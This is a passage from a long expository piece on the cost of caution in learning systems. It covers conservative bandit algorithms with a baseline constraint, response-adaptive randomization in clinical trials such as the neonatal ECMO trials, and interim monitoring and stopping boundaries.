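| 1% | 667 | 111,000 | 71 years |

Halving the tolerance α doubles the extra regret and quadruples the time before it stops being most of the total regret. A busy website could get through 111,000 visitors in a day, but a hospital ward that would need 71 years to see that many patients can't wait that long. The same α therefore holds back a small service much more than a large one.

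Lowering the error probability δ has a much smaller effect. With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% raises L by about 14% under Wu and colleagues' simpler formula.

### Can a better algorithm avoid the price?

In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the floor on average has, on some problem, regret of at least K/(51.5αμ₀) or √(Kn)/7.2, whichever is larger. The worst-case regret of Conservative UCB is within a factor of a constant times L of this bound.

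The proof uses a problem in which all K alternatives are worse than the baseline by a small amount Δ. The learner must still try each one about 1/(4Δ²) times, because it might have been slightly better. These trials lose K/(4Δ) in total, while the floor permits a loss of only αμ₀n. When the tolerance is very small, the floor doesn't allow enough trials to tell whether one of the alternatives is better. The argument uses only the requirement in the final round, so even a hospital that checks the total once, at the end, can't improve on the worst case.

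Caution may lose more reward when an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards. Wu and colleagues' bound on the loss then has an extra term of order KL²/(αμ₀)². For the dosing tool at a tolerance of 5%, again leaving out L and the constants, that term is 4,400 instead of 133, and halving α quadruples it. They don't know whether the problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would lower the bound. The bound in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* for learning from comparisons also grows as 1/α², and so does Garcelon and colleagues' bound for patients who differ. All of these are upper limits, so the actual loss may be lower.

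Du and colleagues show that when the baseline is known and constant, the extra regret eventually stops growing. Once the learner has found something better, its surplus over the baseline grows in proportion to time, while the losses from exploration and bad luck grow more slowly. At some point the learner therefore stops using the baseline, and the caution adds no further regret.

### Why zero tolerance leaves almost no room

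With no tolerance for a shortfall, Conservative UCB never makes its first trial. Suppose the hospital instead allows a total shortfall of ten successes, however long the tool runs. If a new rule might be ten percentage points worse than the protocol, that limit allows about 100 trials. But 100 trials can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 65% from one of 60%. If the new rule is five points better, the tool may well fail to detect this and keep using the protocol, losing five successes in every hundred patients indefinitely.

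Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that this problem is general. If an algorithm's worst-case regret against one favoured action, here the baseline, is B, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least of the order of nK/B, where K now counts all the actions. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, an algorithm that favours no action can keep its regret to about 200 against each. A limit of 100 on regret against the baseline raises the worst-case regret against some other action to 400, and a limit of 10 raises it to 4,000. If the limit stays fixed as the run gets longer, the worst-case regret against every other action grows in proportion to time.

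A percentage tolerance avoids this because the permitted loss, αμ₀n, grows with the length of the run. The benefit disappears if α shrinks as fast as 1/n, because the permitted loss is then constant again.

The impossibility depends on the learner seeing only the result of the action it chose. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), it doesn't arise when the learner sees what every action would have earned. An investor can look up the price of shares they didn't buy, but a hospital can't observe how a patient would have done on a different dose.

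The cost of caution can also be limited when the baseline already tries every action. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where choosing each move a third of the time never loses on average but never exploits a weak opponent. The paper's algorithm starts from such a strategy and learns to win, while losing in expectation at most 1 more than that strategy would over the whole game. Its worst-case regret against the best action depends on how often the baseline chooses its rarest action. If that is once in 100 rounds, the regret is between 10 and 100 times √n, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

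Delayed results add to the learner's losses. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the term "hidden debt" for losses that a learner has already incurred but can't yet see. Its algorithm also needs a baseline that tries every option. The algorithm keeps the expected loss against the baseline very small, but delays add a term of the order of √D to its regret bound, where D is the sum of all the delays. If the hospital treats 30 patients before each result arrives, D reaches 90,000 after 3,000 patients. √D is then 300, while the square root of the number of patients is about 55.

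### When caution is cheap

The extra regret varies widely between problems, which the worst-case bound doesn't show. In Wu and colleagues' more detailed bound, an alternative with gap Δᵢ contributes extra regret proportional to Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ). If the baseline is already the best option, its gap Δ₀ is zero and there is no extra regret.

Two hypothetical hospitals have protocols that succeed with 60% of patients. At the first, the best new rule would succeed with 61% and the other three with 40%. The tool soon discards the three bad rules, and a patient who gets the protocol in the meantime has a chance of success only one percentage point lower than under the best rule. At the second, the best new rule would succeed with 80% and the other three with 55%. The bad rules are only five points worse than the protocol, and each patient kept on the protocol has a chance of success 20 points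 lower than under the best rule. By the formula, the loss from caution is about three times as large at the second hospital for the same tolerance.

Caution does little harm when the status quo is nearly as good as any available alternative, but it does more harm the more patients need a change. The hospital can't tell in advance which situation it is in, because it has to explore to find out.

### What the simulations found

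Wu and colleagues tested the theory in their five-action simulations, where the baseline earns 0.5 and the best alternative 0.6. In one experiment, they ran 10,000 rounds and varied the tolerance from 0 to 1. In another, they kept the tolerance at 10% and varied the number of rounds. Each point on their graphs is an average of about 4,000 runs.

Conservative Bandits compared Conservative UCB with ordinary UCB, BudgetFirst and Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm of Lattimore's that favours one action. Conservative UCB fell further behind ordinary UCB as the tolerance approached zero, but at a tolerance of 10% it eventually did nearly as well. Having to learn the baseline's reward made relatively little difference. BudgetFirst did worse because it had to build a large surplus before exploring. Unbalanced MOSS had very low regret, but it explored heavily at the start and fell below the reward floor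 in the early rounds.

The results agree with the theory about how the extra regret from caution changes, but the theory is a poor guide to its size. Even with the tighter intervals, the formula allows an extra regret of more than 5,400 after 10,000 rounds at a tolerance of 10%, while using the baseline in every round would give a total regret of only 1,000. The experiment also covers just one set of rewards, with a baseline slightly worse than the best option.

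Garcelon and colleagues ran a version of Conservative UCB that used the true average rewards to check the constraint exactly. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while the regret of standard Conservative UCB was much higher. In that test, most of the added regret came from the algorithm's pessimistic estimates of how close it was to the floor, and very little came from the floor itself.

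No real system knows the true averages, but better estimates recover part of the loss. Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten actions each, set the tolerance at 5% and ran the algorithms for a million rounds. They reported the problem on which their improved algorithm had the smallest advantage, and it still cut regret by more than 51%. Tighter accounting of past rewards alone cut regret by 43%, and the better choice of safe actions cut it by 12%.

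Another experiment used real ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people to simulate a service learning a new user's taste. The baseline was the tenth-best joke, and the tolerance was 1%. The improved algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB, the earlier method for users who differ. Checking the floor only at intervals of 5% to 12% of the run brought regret closer to that of an unconstrained learner. So checking less often can reduce regret a good deal in practice, although it can't improve the worst case.

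### Costs that regret does not show

Regret adds up losses without showing who bears them. Suppose a new dosing rule would raise the share of patients who reach the target range from 60% to 70%, and caution delays its general use by a year. At 30 patients a week, about 156 patients who would have reached the range under the new rule miss it. None of them is likely to complain, because each received the standard of care. A patient harmed by an experimental dose is much easier to identify, so a hospital that responds to complaints will tend to set its tolerance too low.

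The bandit model also leaves out improvements that depend on wide use. It compares the system with the best action on a fixed list, but a more widely used product may collect data that lets its developers build something new. Delaying the current improvement then also delays those that would have followed it.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) is a well-known attempt to estimate the harm caused by caution. At the time, developers of self-driving cars had only small test fleets with safety drivers. More than 37,000 people had died on US roads in 2016. In the report, the researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare releasing cars that were slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were nearly perfect.

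In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve as they cover more miles and are about 90% safer by 2035. They account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

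Consumers could not buy such a car in 2020, and the totals are best read as an illustration of how delay adds up. They depend heavily on how much the cars are assumed to improve. If cars that were 10% safer had replaced every vehicle at once and never improved, they would have saved about 3,700 lives a year at the 2016 death toll, or 185,000 over 50 years. Most of the 1.1 million therefore comes from later progress. If developers could make similar progress with test fleets and simulation, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

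RAND also acknowledged that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would, so Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". It noted too that there was no accepted way to show that a car had reached either standard. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

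The model counts against requiring a new system to be far better than the status quo before anyone may use it. It is sometimes used to argue against caution in general, but its early-release policy still requires cars to be safer than the average driver from the first day, which is a baseline rule with no tolerance for loss.

### Do people object to experiments more than to untested changes?

Public reaction can also make learning harder. An operator who expects complaints about an experiment may leave the system as it is, or change it for everyone without a test.

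Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, examined such reactions in 16 studies with 5,873 participants from three populations. The scenarios covered nine domains. One scenario, which UnHerd describes, involved a checklist for doctors meant to reduce deadly infections. The studies compared opinions of giving everyone policy A, giving everyone policy B, and randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which worked better. People often approved of giving everyone either untested policy but disapproved of the experiment. The researchers call this the "A/B effect".

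In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute the statistics. Their own research had found that people don't dislike a company's experiment more than the worst policy in it. They retested seven of the nine scenarios, and the effect disappeared in all seven once they corrected the analysis.

An invented example shows how the two readings can differ. Suppose 20% of people object to policy A and a different 20% object to policy B. An experiment that uses both would then draw objections from 40% of people, twice as many as either policy alone, even if nobody objects to experiments as such.

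Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tried to decide between these explanations in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. They concluded that some people do object to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. This supports the original reading but doesn't mean that every objection to an experiment is of this kind.

The experiment may be an operator's least popular choice under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If people object to the worst option, a floor under every decision should help by keeping out clearly inferior options, but it won't change their minds if they dislike random assignment itself. Rethinking Clinical Trials, in its notes on a talk by Meyer, suggests telling patients openly that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking them to help find out.

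The rule could make the problem worse if it covers only changes that an operator calls experiments. A company barred from showing a new page to a random 20% of its visitors could then avoid the limit by showing it to all of them, and it would learn less about whether the page was any good.

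## What did the dispute over adaptive clinical trials establish?

Medical researchers have argued since 1933 about how to learn from patients while treating them. That year, William Thompson proposed that a trial should send more patients to whichever treatment seems better so far. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, he worried about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. Statisticians now call his approach response-adaptive randomization, in which the odds of assignment to each treatment change as results come in.

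Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, think response-adaptive randomization was the first adaptive trial design proposed. Thompson's version is now very popular in machine learning, but trial statisticians still disagree about whether to use the method at all. One critic they quote advises anyone offered it to "Just Say No".

### How the odds change

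To illustrate Thompson's method, suppose a hospital compares its dosing protocol with one new rule, and each patient either reaches the target range or doesn't.

1. Before the trial, treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for both options. The first patient has a 50% chance of each.
2. After each result, work out how likely each success rate has become.
3. From this, calculate the probability that the new rule has the higher success rate.
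4. Give the next patient the new rule with that probability.

If 6 of 10 patients have succeeded under the new rule and 4 of 10 under the protocol, the new rule has about an 80% probability of being better. The next patient therefore has an 80% chance of getting it, which is a large shift based on two extra successes. The statisticians Thall and Wathen later proposed ways to reduce these swings. One is to take the square root of the odds, so that 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1 and the next patient's chance is 67%.

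Another family of methods steers the trial towards a target split of patients between the two options. One well-known target minimises the number of failures for a given statistical power (the chance that the trial detects a real difference). If the protocol succeeds with 60% of patients and the new rule with 70%, this target assigns only 52% of patients to the new rule. The same name therefore covers methods that may give nearly everyone the option that appears better and methods that split patients almost equally. Much of the dispute comes from judging all these methods by just one of them.

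### Three trials of an artificial lung for newborns

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung. By the early 1980s, three centres had used it on 40 newborns weighing over 2 kg who seemed about to die, and 28 of them survived. Doctors at the University of Michigan wanted a randomized trial but didn't want to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the babies. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, a method called randomized play-the-winner.

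The method works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. A random draw decides each baby's treatment, and the ball goes back. If the baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, the statistician adds an ECMO ball. Otherwise, the statistician adds a conventional ball. Once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind, the draws end and every later baby gets that treatment.

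The first baby was assigned to ECMO and lived. The second was assigned to conventional care and died, which left three ECMO balls to one for conventional care. Every later draw selected ECMO, so only one baby received conventional care. All 11 babies who received ECMO survived. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival".

Few people outside the trial found this convincing, because the comparison group was one baby. He was the oldest of the twelve when he entered the study and tied for the lightest, so he may have been unusually ill. The design made such a small comparison group quite likely. If ECMO saved every baby and conventional care saved none, ten draws from that urn would assign an average of only two babies to conventional care, with a 36% chance of one or none. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or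 three balls of each kind. Three of each would have raised the average to about three babies.

Old hospital records also supported ECMO. The doctors used them to estimate each baby's risk of dying, and admitted only those whose risk they put at 80% or more. If that estimate was right, the chance of 11 survivors out of 11 without any benefit from ECMO was about one in 50 million. But the randomization adds almost nothing to this argument. Anyone who doubted that the records still applied had only one baby on conventional care for comparison. In the two larger trials that followed, far more than 20% of the babies on conventional care survived. Those trials had different entry criteria, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the doubts were reasonable.

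| Trial | How it assigned babies | Survivors on conventional care | Survivors on ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Urn that favoured the more successful treatment | 0 of 1 | 11 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989 | Equal odds until four deaths in one group, then the other treatment for all | 6 of 10 | 28 of 29 |
| Britain, 1996 | Equal odds throughout | 38 of 92 | 63 of 93 |

Pearl O'Rourke ran the Boston trial, and *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* gives its counts. Most of the babies who received ECMO entered after the trial had switched to giving it to every baby, so no babies were getting conventional care for comparison.

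Consent was a further problem. The Michigan doctors asked parents for consent only if their baby had been randomly assigned to ECMO, reasoning that only a new treatment requires it. They also wanted to spare distraught families a choice they might later blame themselves for. The doctors therefore never asked the parents of the baby on conventional care to agree to random assignment. *Pediatric ECMO Research* reports controversy over the consent procedures in both American trials.

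The trial reported in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) settled the main question. It compared a policy of referring babies to an ECMO centre with continued care at their own hospital. It enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals and stopped early on the advice of an independent committee, which had seen a clear advantage for ECMO. Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002) pooled all four randomized trials of newborns in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* and found that ECMO cut the risk of death before going home by more than half. The British trial contributed nearly all the weight in that estimate.

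If the babies assigned to conventional care in the British trial had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 fewer would have died. The earlier Michigan trial exposed only one baby to the treatment that turned out to be worse, but it gave other doctors too little reason to change what they did. Looking back on the British trial in *Our study 20 years on*, Macrae and Field (2016) write that the "poor quality" of the two early American trials held back ECMO's spread. A better Michigan trial might not have made the British one unnecessary, since doctors also lacked evidence on cost. Still, a design that protects the patients in a trial can harm other patients if doctors don't believe the result.

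The episode also damaged the method's reputation. Robertson and colleagues found that trialists hardly used response-adaptive randomization for the next twenty years.

### How large is the benefit?

In 2011 Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin reopened the argument with an article on whether the method was useful. In simulations, they compared Thall and Wathen's procedure with trials that kept the odds of assignment fixed, and concluded that the procedure gave patients little or no benefit. They argued that equal groups provide roughly the most information per patient, so a trial with unequal groups must enrol more people to reach the same power, and some of those extra patients will get the worse treatment.

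Hongjian Zhu, William Rosenberger and Feifang Hu wrote a reply that year but missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters. It appeared as part of Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*. They accepted that a fair comparison has to hold power fixed. For each method, they simulated 10,000 trials, adjusted the number of patients until the trial had an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and then counted the treatment failures. These are their results when the old treatment succeeds with 20% of patients and the new one with 35%.

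| Method | Patients needed | Share on the worse treatment | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 219 | 50% | 159 |
| Fixed odds of 2 to 1 for the new treatment | 240 | 33% | 168 |
| Thall and Wathen | 218 | 32% | 152 |
| Hu and Zhang | 210 | 43% | 150 |

Hu and Zhang's method, which steers towards a target split, needed nine fewer patients than equal odds and had nine fewer failures. It can give more information than equal groups because a yes-or-no result varies most when its chance is near 50%. Results vary more at the new treatment's 35% success rate than at the other's 20%, so it helps to have more patients on the new treatment. Above 50% the effect reverses, and at success rates of 60% and 70% the most informative split gives slightly more patients the worse treatment. For the dosing tool, then, the most informative split is not the best one for patients.

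The reduction of nine failures overstates the benefit of Hu and Zhang's method, because the nine people who stay out of the trial still need treatment. If they get the old treatment, about seven of them will fail anyway, so the method prevents about two failures over the same 219 people. Counted the same way, Thall and Wathen's procedure, which Korn and Freidlin criticized, prevents about six, but it needs a larger trial.

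Zhu and colleagues call the reduction in failures "modest", so the two sides are fairly close on what adaptive odds can do in a simple trial of two treatments. They disagree more about how far results from a single procedure generalize. In a commentary printed with the letter, Sofía Villar lists the assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's result. Their simulated trials couldn't stop early, for example, though adaptive odds probably work best with early stopping. They also assumed that the old treatment is never better than the new one. That assumption makes fixed odds in favour of the new treatment look harmless, and it removes the risk of doing worse than the old treatment, which a baseline constraint is meant to control. Villar points out that the old treatment sometimes wins even in late-stage trials.

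Use of the method has grown from a low base. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026), an editorial with the same title as the 2023 review, summarizes three recent surveys. The largest, which covers 65 trials, found that adaptive odds reduced the required number of patients by 22%. It also found that 71% of the trials did not clearly report how they had implemented the statistics, which makes the reduction hard for an outsider to check. Another survey found that adaptive trials had supplied pivotal evidence for approved drugs, including lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease.

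### When luck or time misleads the method

An adaptive trial can shift patients towards the worse treatment. If the better treatment has a few unlucky results early on, the trial assigns fewer patients to it and so collects little of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

To measure this risk, Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients in which the treatments succeeded 25% and 35% of the time. Assigning patients by coin toss produced 60 successes on average, and giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 70. Thompson's method averaged 65, half of the possible gain. But in 14% of its trials, the worse treatment went to over 20 more patients than the better one, compared with 7% of the coin-toss trials. In the worst 2.5% of trials using Thompson's method, at least 191 of the 200 patients got the worse treatment.

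A method that steered towards a target split almost never went wrong in this way (0.3% of trials), but it averaged only 61 successes. Reacting strongly to early results helps more patients on average but also causes occasional bad failures. The risk is lower in larger trials and when the treatments differ more. With 654 patients, Thompson's method favoured the worse treatment by more than a tenth of the total in 4% of trials. When the better treatment's success rate was above about 40%, every adaptive method in the comparison was less likely to produce such an imbalance than assigning patients by coin toss.

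Changes over time cause another kind of error. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and success rates rise from 50% for the first hundred patients to 70% for the next hundred because the later patients are healthier. The trial splits the first hundred equally between the treatments, then gives treatment B to 80 of the second hundred after B has a lucky run. At the end, A's success rate is 56% and B's is 62%, only because a larger share of B's patients came late.

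A trial that tests at the usual significance level should wrongly declare a difference about 5% of the time. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 100-patient trials in which success rates rose by up to 24 percentage points under both treatments. With the largest rise, an algorithm that strongly favours the apparent winner gave false positives in almost 25% of trials, and Thall and Wathen's procedure did so in almost 15%. A method with a moderate target split stayed just above 5%. Statisticians can correct for such trends, for instance by comparing only patients who entered at about the same time, but this usually reduces the trial's power to detect a real difference.

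Such a trend can also harm patients directly. *A new mathematical analysis of randomized trials applied to critical care syndromes* considers trials that group several diseases under one label. If the early patients mostly have a disease that the treatment helps, the odds of being assigned that treatment rise. If later patients mostly have a disease that it makes worse, more of them will receive it than if the odds had stayed fixed.

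One protection is to keep a set share of patients on the standard treatment. A leukaemia trial described in *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* compared a standard drug combination with two experimental ones. The investigators kept one third of patients on the standard combination while they adjusted the odds of receiving each of the other two. After 24 patients, the chance of receiving one of the experimental combinations had fallen to about 7%, and the investigators dropped that combination.

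A learning system under a baseline constraint needs similar protection. If the hospital's patients become healthier over time, the new dosing rule will look better than it is, because the constraint kept it largely out of use at the start, when patients were sicker. The algorithm then records a surplus that the new rule did not produce. To detect this error, the hospital would have to keep giving the old protocol to some randomly chosen patients even after the new rule appeared to be better.

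### Do unequal odds wrong anyone?

Doctors are supposed to give each patient the treatment they think best, which seems to rule out assigning treatments at random. An early answer was that a doctor may randomize when personally unsure which treatment is better, but under that rule even a hunch would rule out randomizing. In 1987 the ethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a different standard, clinical equipoise, under which a trial is acceptable while the expert community is genuinely uncertain or divided about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers one treatment can then take part if informed colleagues prefer the other.

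Adaptive odds look like a violation because a trial that has moved to assigning treatments at 80 to 20 still gives one patient in five the treatment its own data disfavour.

In 2026 the journal *Clinical Trials* published an exchange on adaptive designs, beginning with *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 113 statisticians, ethicists, regulators, patients and others. Baas and colleagues ask investigators to justify whichever design they choose by its effects on knowledge, participants and scarce resources. On this view, a fixed design also needs a defence. If its planners misjudge how much results will vary, the trial may end without an answer, and its patients will have taken risks for nothing. They also advise against adaptation in some cases, such as when large changes over time are likely.

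Three statisticians, Colin Begg, Stephen Senn and Janet Wittes, wrote commentaries, and Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) responded in *Rejoinder*. Part of the disagreement was over terminology, since Wittes and Senn each defined "adaptive" differently from the opening article. Senn remarked that the parties often talk past each other. Begg had a more fundamental objection and, according to the rejoinder, called response-adaptive randomization "explicitly unethical".

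Baas and colleagues reply that this objection takes equipoise to mean an equal split of expert opinion, which is rare even at the start of a trial. Suppose 40% of experts favour one treatment and prescribe it to their own patients. If those doctors may prescribe it outright, a trial may surely assign it with some probability. Unequal odds therefore wrong nobody, as long as a reasonable minority of experts would recommend each treatment that a patient might get.

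This argument removes the 50/50 requirement, but it works only if some of the minority who favour a treatment would still recommend it after seeing the interim results. Investigators normally keep those results confidential, so outside experts may go on disagreeing only because they haven't seen the data. The minority might vanish if its members learned that the trial was already assigning fewer patients to the treatment. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether interim data are too weak to disturb equipoise, as some ethicists hold.

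Begg's objection also gives little support to equal odds. If it is wrong to give a patient a 20% chance of the treatment that has done less well so far, a 50% chance is worse. The objection, if accepted, is a reason to stop the trial. A supporter of equal odds can repeat Korn and Freidlin's claim that equal odds produce a reliable result sooner, so fewer patients overall get the worse treatment. Whether that is true depends on the success rates and the method.

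The right balance also depends on how many people the result will affect. Robertson and colleagues compare coronary artery disease, where almost all the patients who could benefit are outside the trial, with a rare childhood cancer, where a large share may be in it. For heart disease, a trustworthy answer matters far more than trial patients' chances of getting the better treatment. The case for favouring the treatment that seems to be working is stronger for the rare cancer, because few future patients would benefit from a better answer.

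### Trials and systems in use

A trial is run to reach a conclusion that other people will act on. The dosing tool only has to choose good doses, which it can do without establishing how much better one rule is than another. The loss of statistical power that troubled Korn and Freidlin therefore matters less for the tool, until the hospital wants to persuade others. If the tool had quickly settled on one dose, its records would have the same weakness as the Michigan trial, with plenty of patients on the chosen option and hardly any on the alternative.

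The tool also has no end date, and patients may not know that it is learning. Medical researchers have begun to confront the lack of an end date in platform trials, which can add new treatments indefinitely. Heynemann and colleagues argue that clinical equipoise is difficult to apply to such trials, partly because nobody has settled who should confirm it each time a trial adds a treatment.

Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, replies that the principle should constrain the design. Investigators should start when experts are most divided, decide in advance what evidence will settle each question, and use as few patients as possible to get it. When the evidence reaches one of those thresholds, they should ask the patients for consent again, even if this slows the trial. A tool that updates after every patient has no such thresholds unless the hospital sets them.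 The hospital could, for example, treat each new dosing rule as a separate question, with its own starting point and explanation to patients.

Trials also have a committee that watches for harm. Wittes raised concerns about the demands adaptive designs place on these committees. Baas and colleagues answer that members must understand the algorithm but shouldn't overrule it without a clear safety reason, because arbitrary changes would invalidate the trial's error rates. Overrides are less of a threat to a conservative learner's guarantees. If a doctor switches a patient from an experimental dose back to the baseline, the tool loses some information, but the switch doesn't put its guaranteed minimum performance at risk.

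### What a baseline constraint would have permitted

Under a baseline constraint, the Michigan trial could have put eleven babies on conventional care and one on ECMO, the reverse of its actual allocation. Suppose the baseline is conventional care, with a survival rate of 20%, and the tolerance is 10%. If Conservative UCB starts with no data on ECMO, it must put nine babies on conventional care before it can try ECMO, and about seven of the nine would be expected to die. At the hospital's enrollment rate, that would have taken more than a year. The tenth baby could have ECMO. Even if that baby lived, one survival would be too little evidence to allow ECMO again immediately, so the eleventh and twelfth babies would get conventional care.

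The answer changes if the algorithm may count the 40 earlier babies, of whom 28 survived. The lower end of a 99% confidence interval for ECMO's survival rate is then about 50%, far above the 18% that the floor requires, so the constraint would have allowed ECMO for every baby from the first day. The outcome therefore depends on whether uncontrolled results from earlier patients are good enough evidence, which is what the doctors disagreed about. That question can't be settled mathematically, because someone has to decide which data to enter before the algorithm runs.

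The British trial would have failed the test if its organizers had ignored ECMO's earlier results. Assigning half of the babies to a treatment that might save none of them could cut survival by half, so the trial would have passed only with a tolerance of 50%. The same is true of any trial that randomly assigns half its patients to a treatment with no accepted record. Ethics committees approve such trials because the principle of clinical equipoise gives equal weight to the risk that the new treatment is worse and the risk that the old one is.

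A baseline constraint rules out treatment that does worse than conventional care, but it always permits giving another patient conventional care, however strong the evidence for ECMO has become. The committee overseeing the British trial advised stopping it because too many babies in the conventional group were dying. With conventional care as the baseline, the 54 deaths in that group would not have breached the constraint.

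## When should a learning system stop, switch or go back?

The committee overseeing the British ECMO trial had to judge when the advantage of one treatment was too large to be luck. The operator of a learning system has to make the same judgement, usually far more often. The operator can go back to the baseline if a new option seems to be doing harm, switch everyone to the new option if it seems better, or drop it and try something else if it seems to make no difference. On a busy website new results arrive every second, so operators may be tempted to check constantly and act as soon as a difference looks real.

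### Why repeated checks mislead

When two options are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level declares a difference 5% of the time. Each further look at the growing data increases the chance of at least one such false alarm. The University of Washington lecture notes *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give an overall rate of 14.2% with five evenly spaced looks and 19.3% with ten. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain eventually.

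*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial in which both treatments have a true success rate of 30%. At one point, 45 of 143 patients had succeeded on one treatment and 29 of 143 on the other, a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap was still 16 patients at the end of the trial, but the groups were by then so much larger that it could easily have arisen by chance.

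In 1974 Klim McPherson published a two-page note for doctors with a table of stricter thresholds for repeated testing. Investigators who plan ten looks at their data can hold the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by testing at the 1.07% level each time (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Software companies later ran into the same problem with repeated testing. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives an example in which testing after every observation raises the false-alarm rate to 26.1%, and mentions a testing tool with code to stop an experiment automatically once a result looked significant.

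### Stricter thresholds for early looks

McPherson's table uses the same threshold at every look, as does the method Stuart Pocock published in 1977. The drawback of Pocock's method is that the last test is also strict, so a trial can finish with a result that fails it but would have passed an ordinary test. Pocock himself recommends against the method. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that are extremely strict at first and almost ordinary at the end. The thresholds for five evenly spaced looks are as follows.

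| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

Looking at the data early requires few extra patients under the O'Brien-Fleming approach. In an example from the University of Washington notes, a trial needs 165 patients per group if nobody looks before the end. With four looks, it needs 168 under O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds and 195 under Pocock's.

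Both methods require a fixed number of evenly spaced looks at the data, which is awkward when a committee meets on set dates and patients enrol unevenly. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method, alpha spending. ("Alpha" here is the statisticians' name for the false-alarm rate, not the tolerance α.) Investigators decide in advance how much of the permitted false-alarm rate they may have used up by each stage of the trial.

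Suppose a trial will end after 200 deaths, with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit. A popular rule limits the chance of having made that error to 2[1 − Φ(2.24/√t)] by the time a share t of those deaths has occurred, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the investigators happen to look at the data after 58, 110 and 200 deaths, the schedule is as follows. The boundary is the difference needed to declare a benefit, measured in standard errors, which show how much the difference would typically vary by luck.

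| Deaths so far | Total spent | Boundary | Deaths without and with the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.003% | 4.00 | 45 and 13 |
| 110 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 70 and 40 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 1.97 | 114 and 86 |

The last column gives the approximate split of deaths that would cross the boundary if the two groups are the same size. The required gap shrinks only slightly, from 32 deaths to 30 to 28, but a split of 45 to 13 is much less likely to occur by chance than one of 114 to 86.

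Alpha spending still assumes that the results don't influence when people check them. A manager who checks the dosing tool's figures an extra time because they seem promising breaks that assumption.

### What a committee adds to the formula

A large trial usually has a monitoring board of three to nine outside experts, who see the results while the investigators do not. The board normally treats a boundary as guidance. Ciolino and colleagues advise considering it along with side effects, data quality and news from other trials. Without a stopping rule set in advance, the board has to improvise, which Baas and colleagues say can delay stopping and raise the false-alarm rate.

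The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what a board can contribute and how it can go wrong. The trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that the investigators proposed testing only for benefit, but the board added a boundary for harm.

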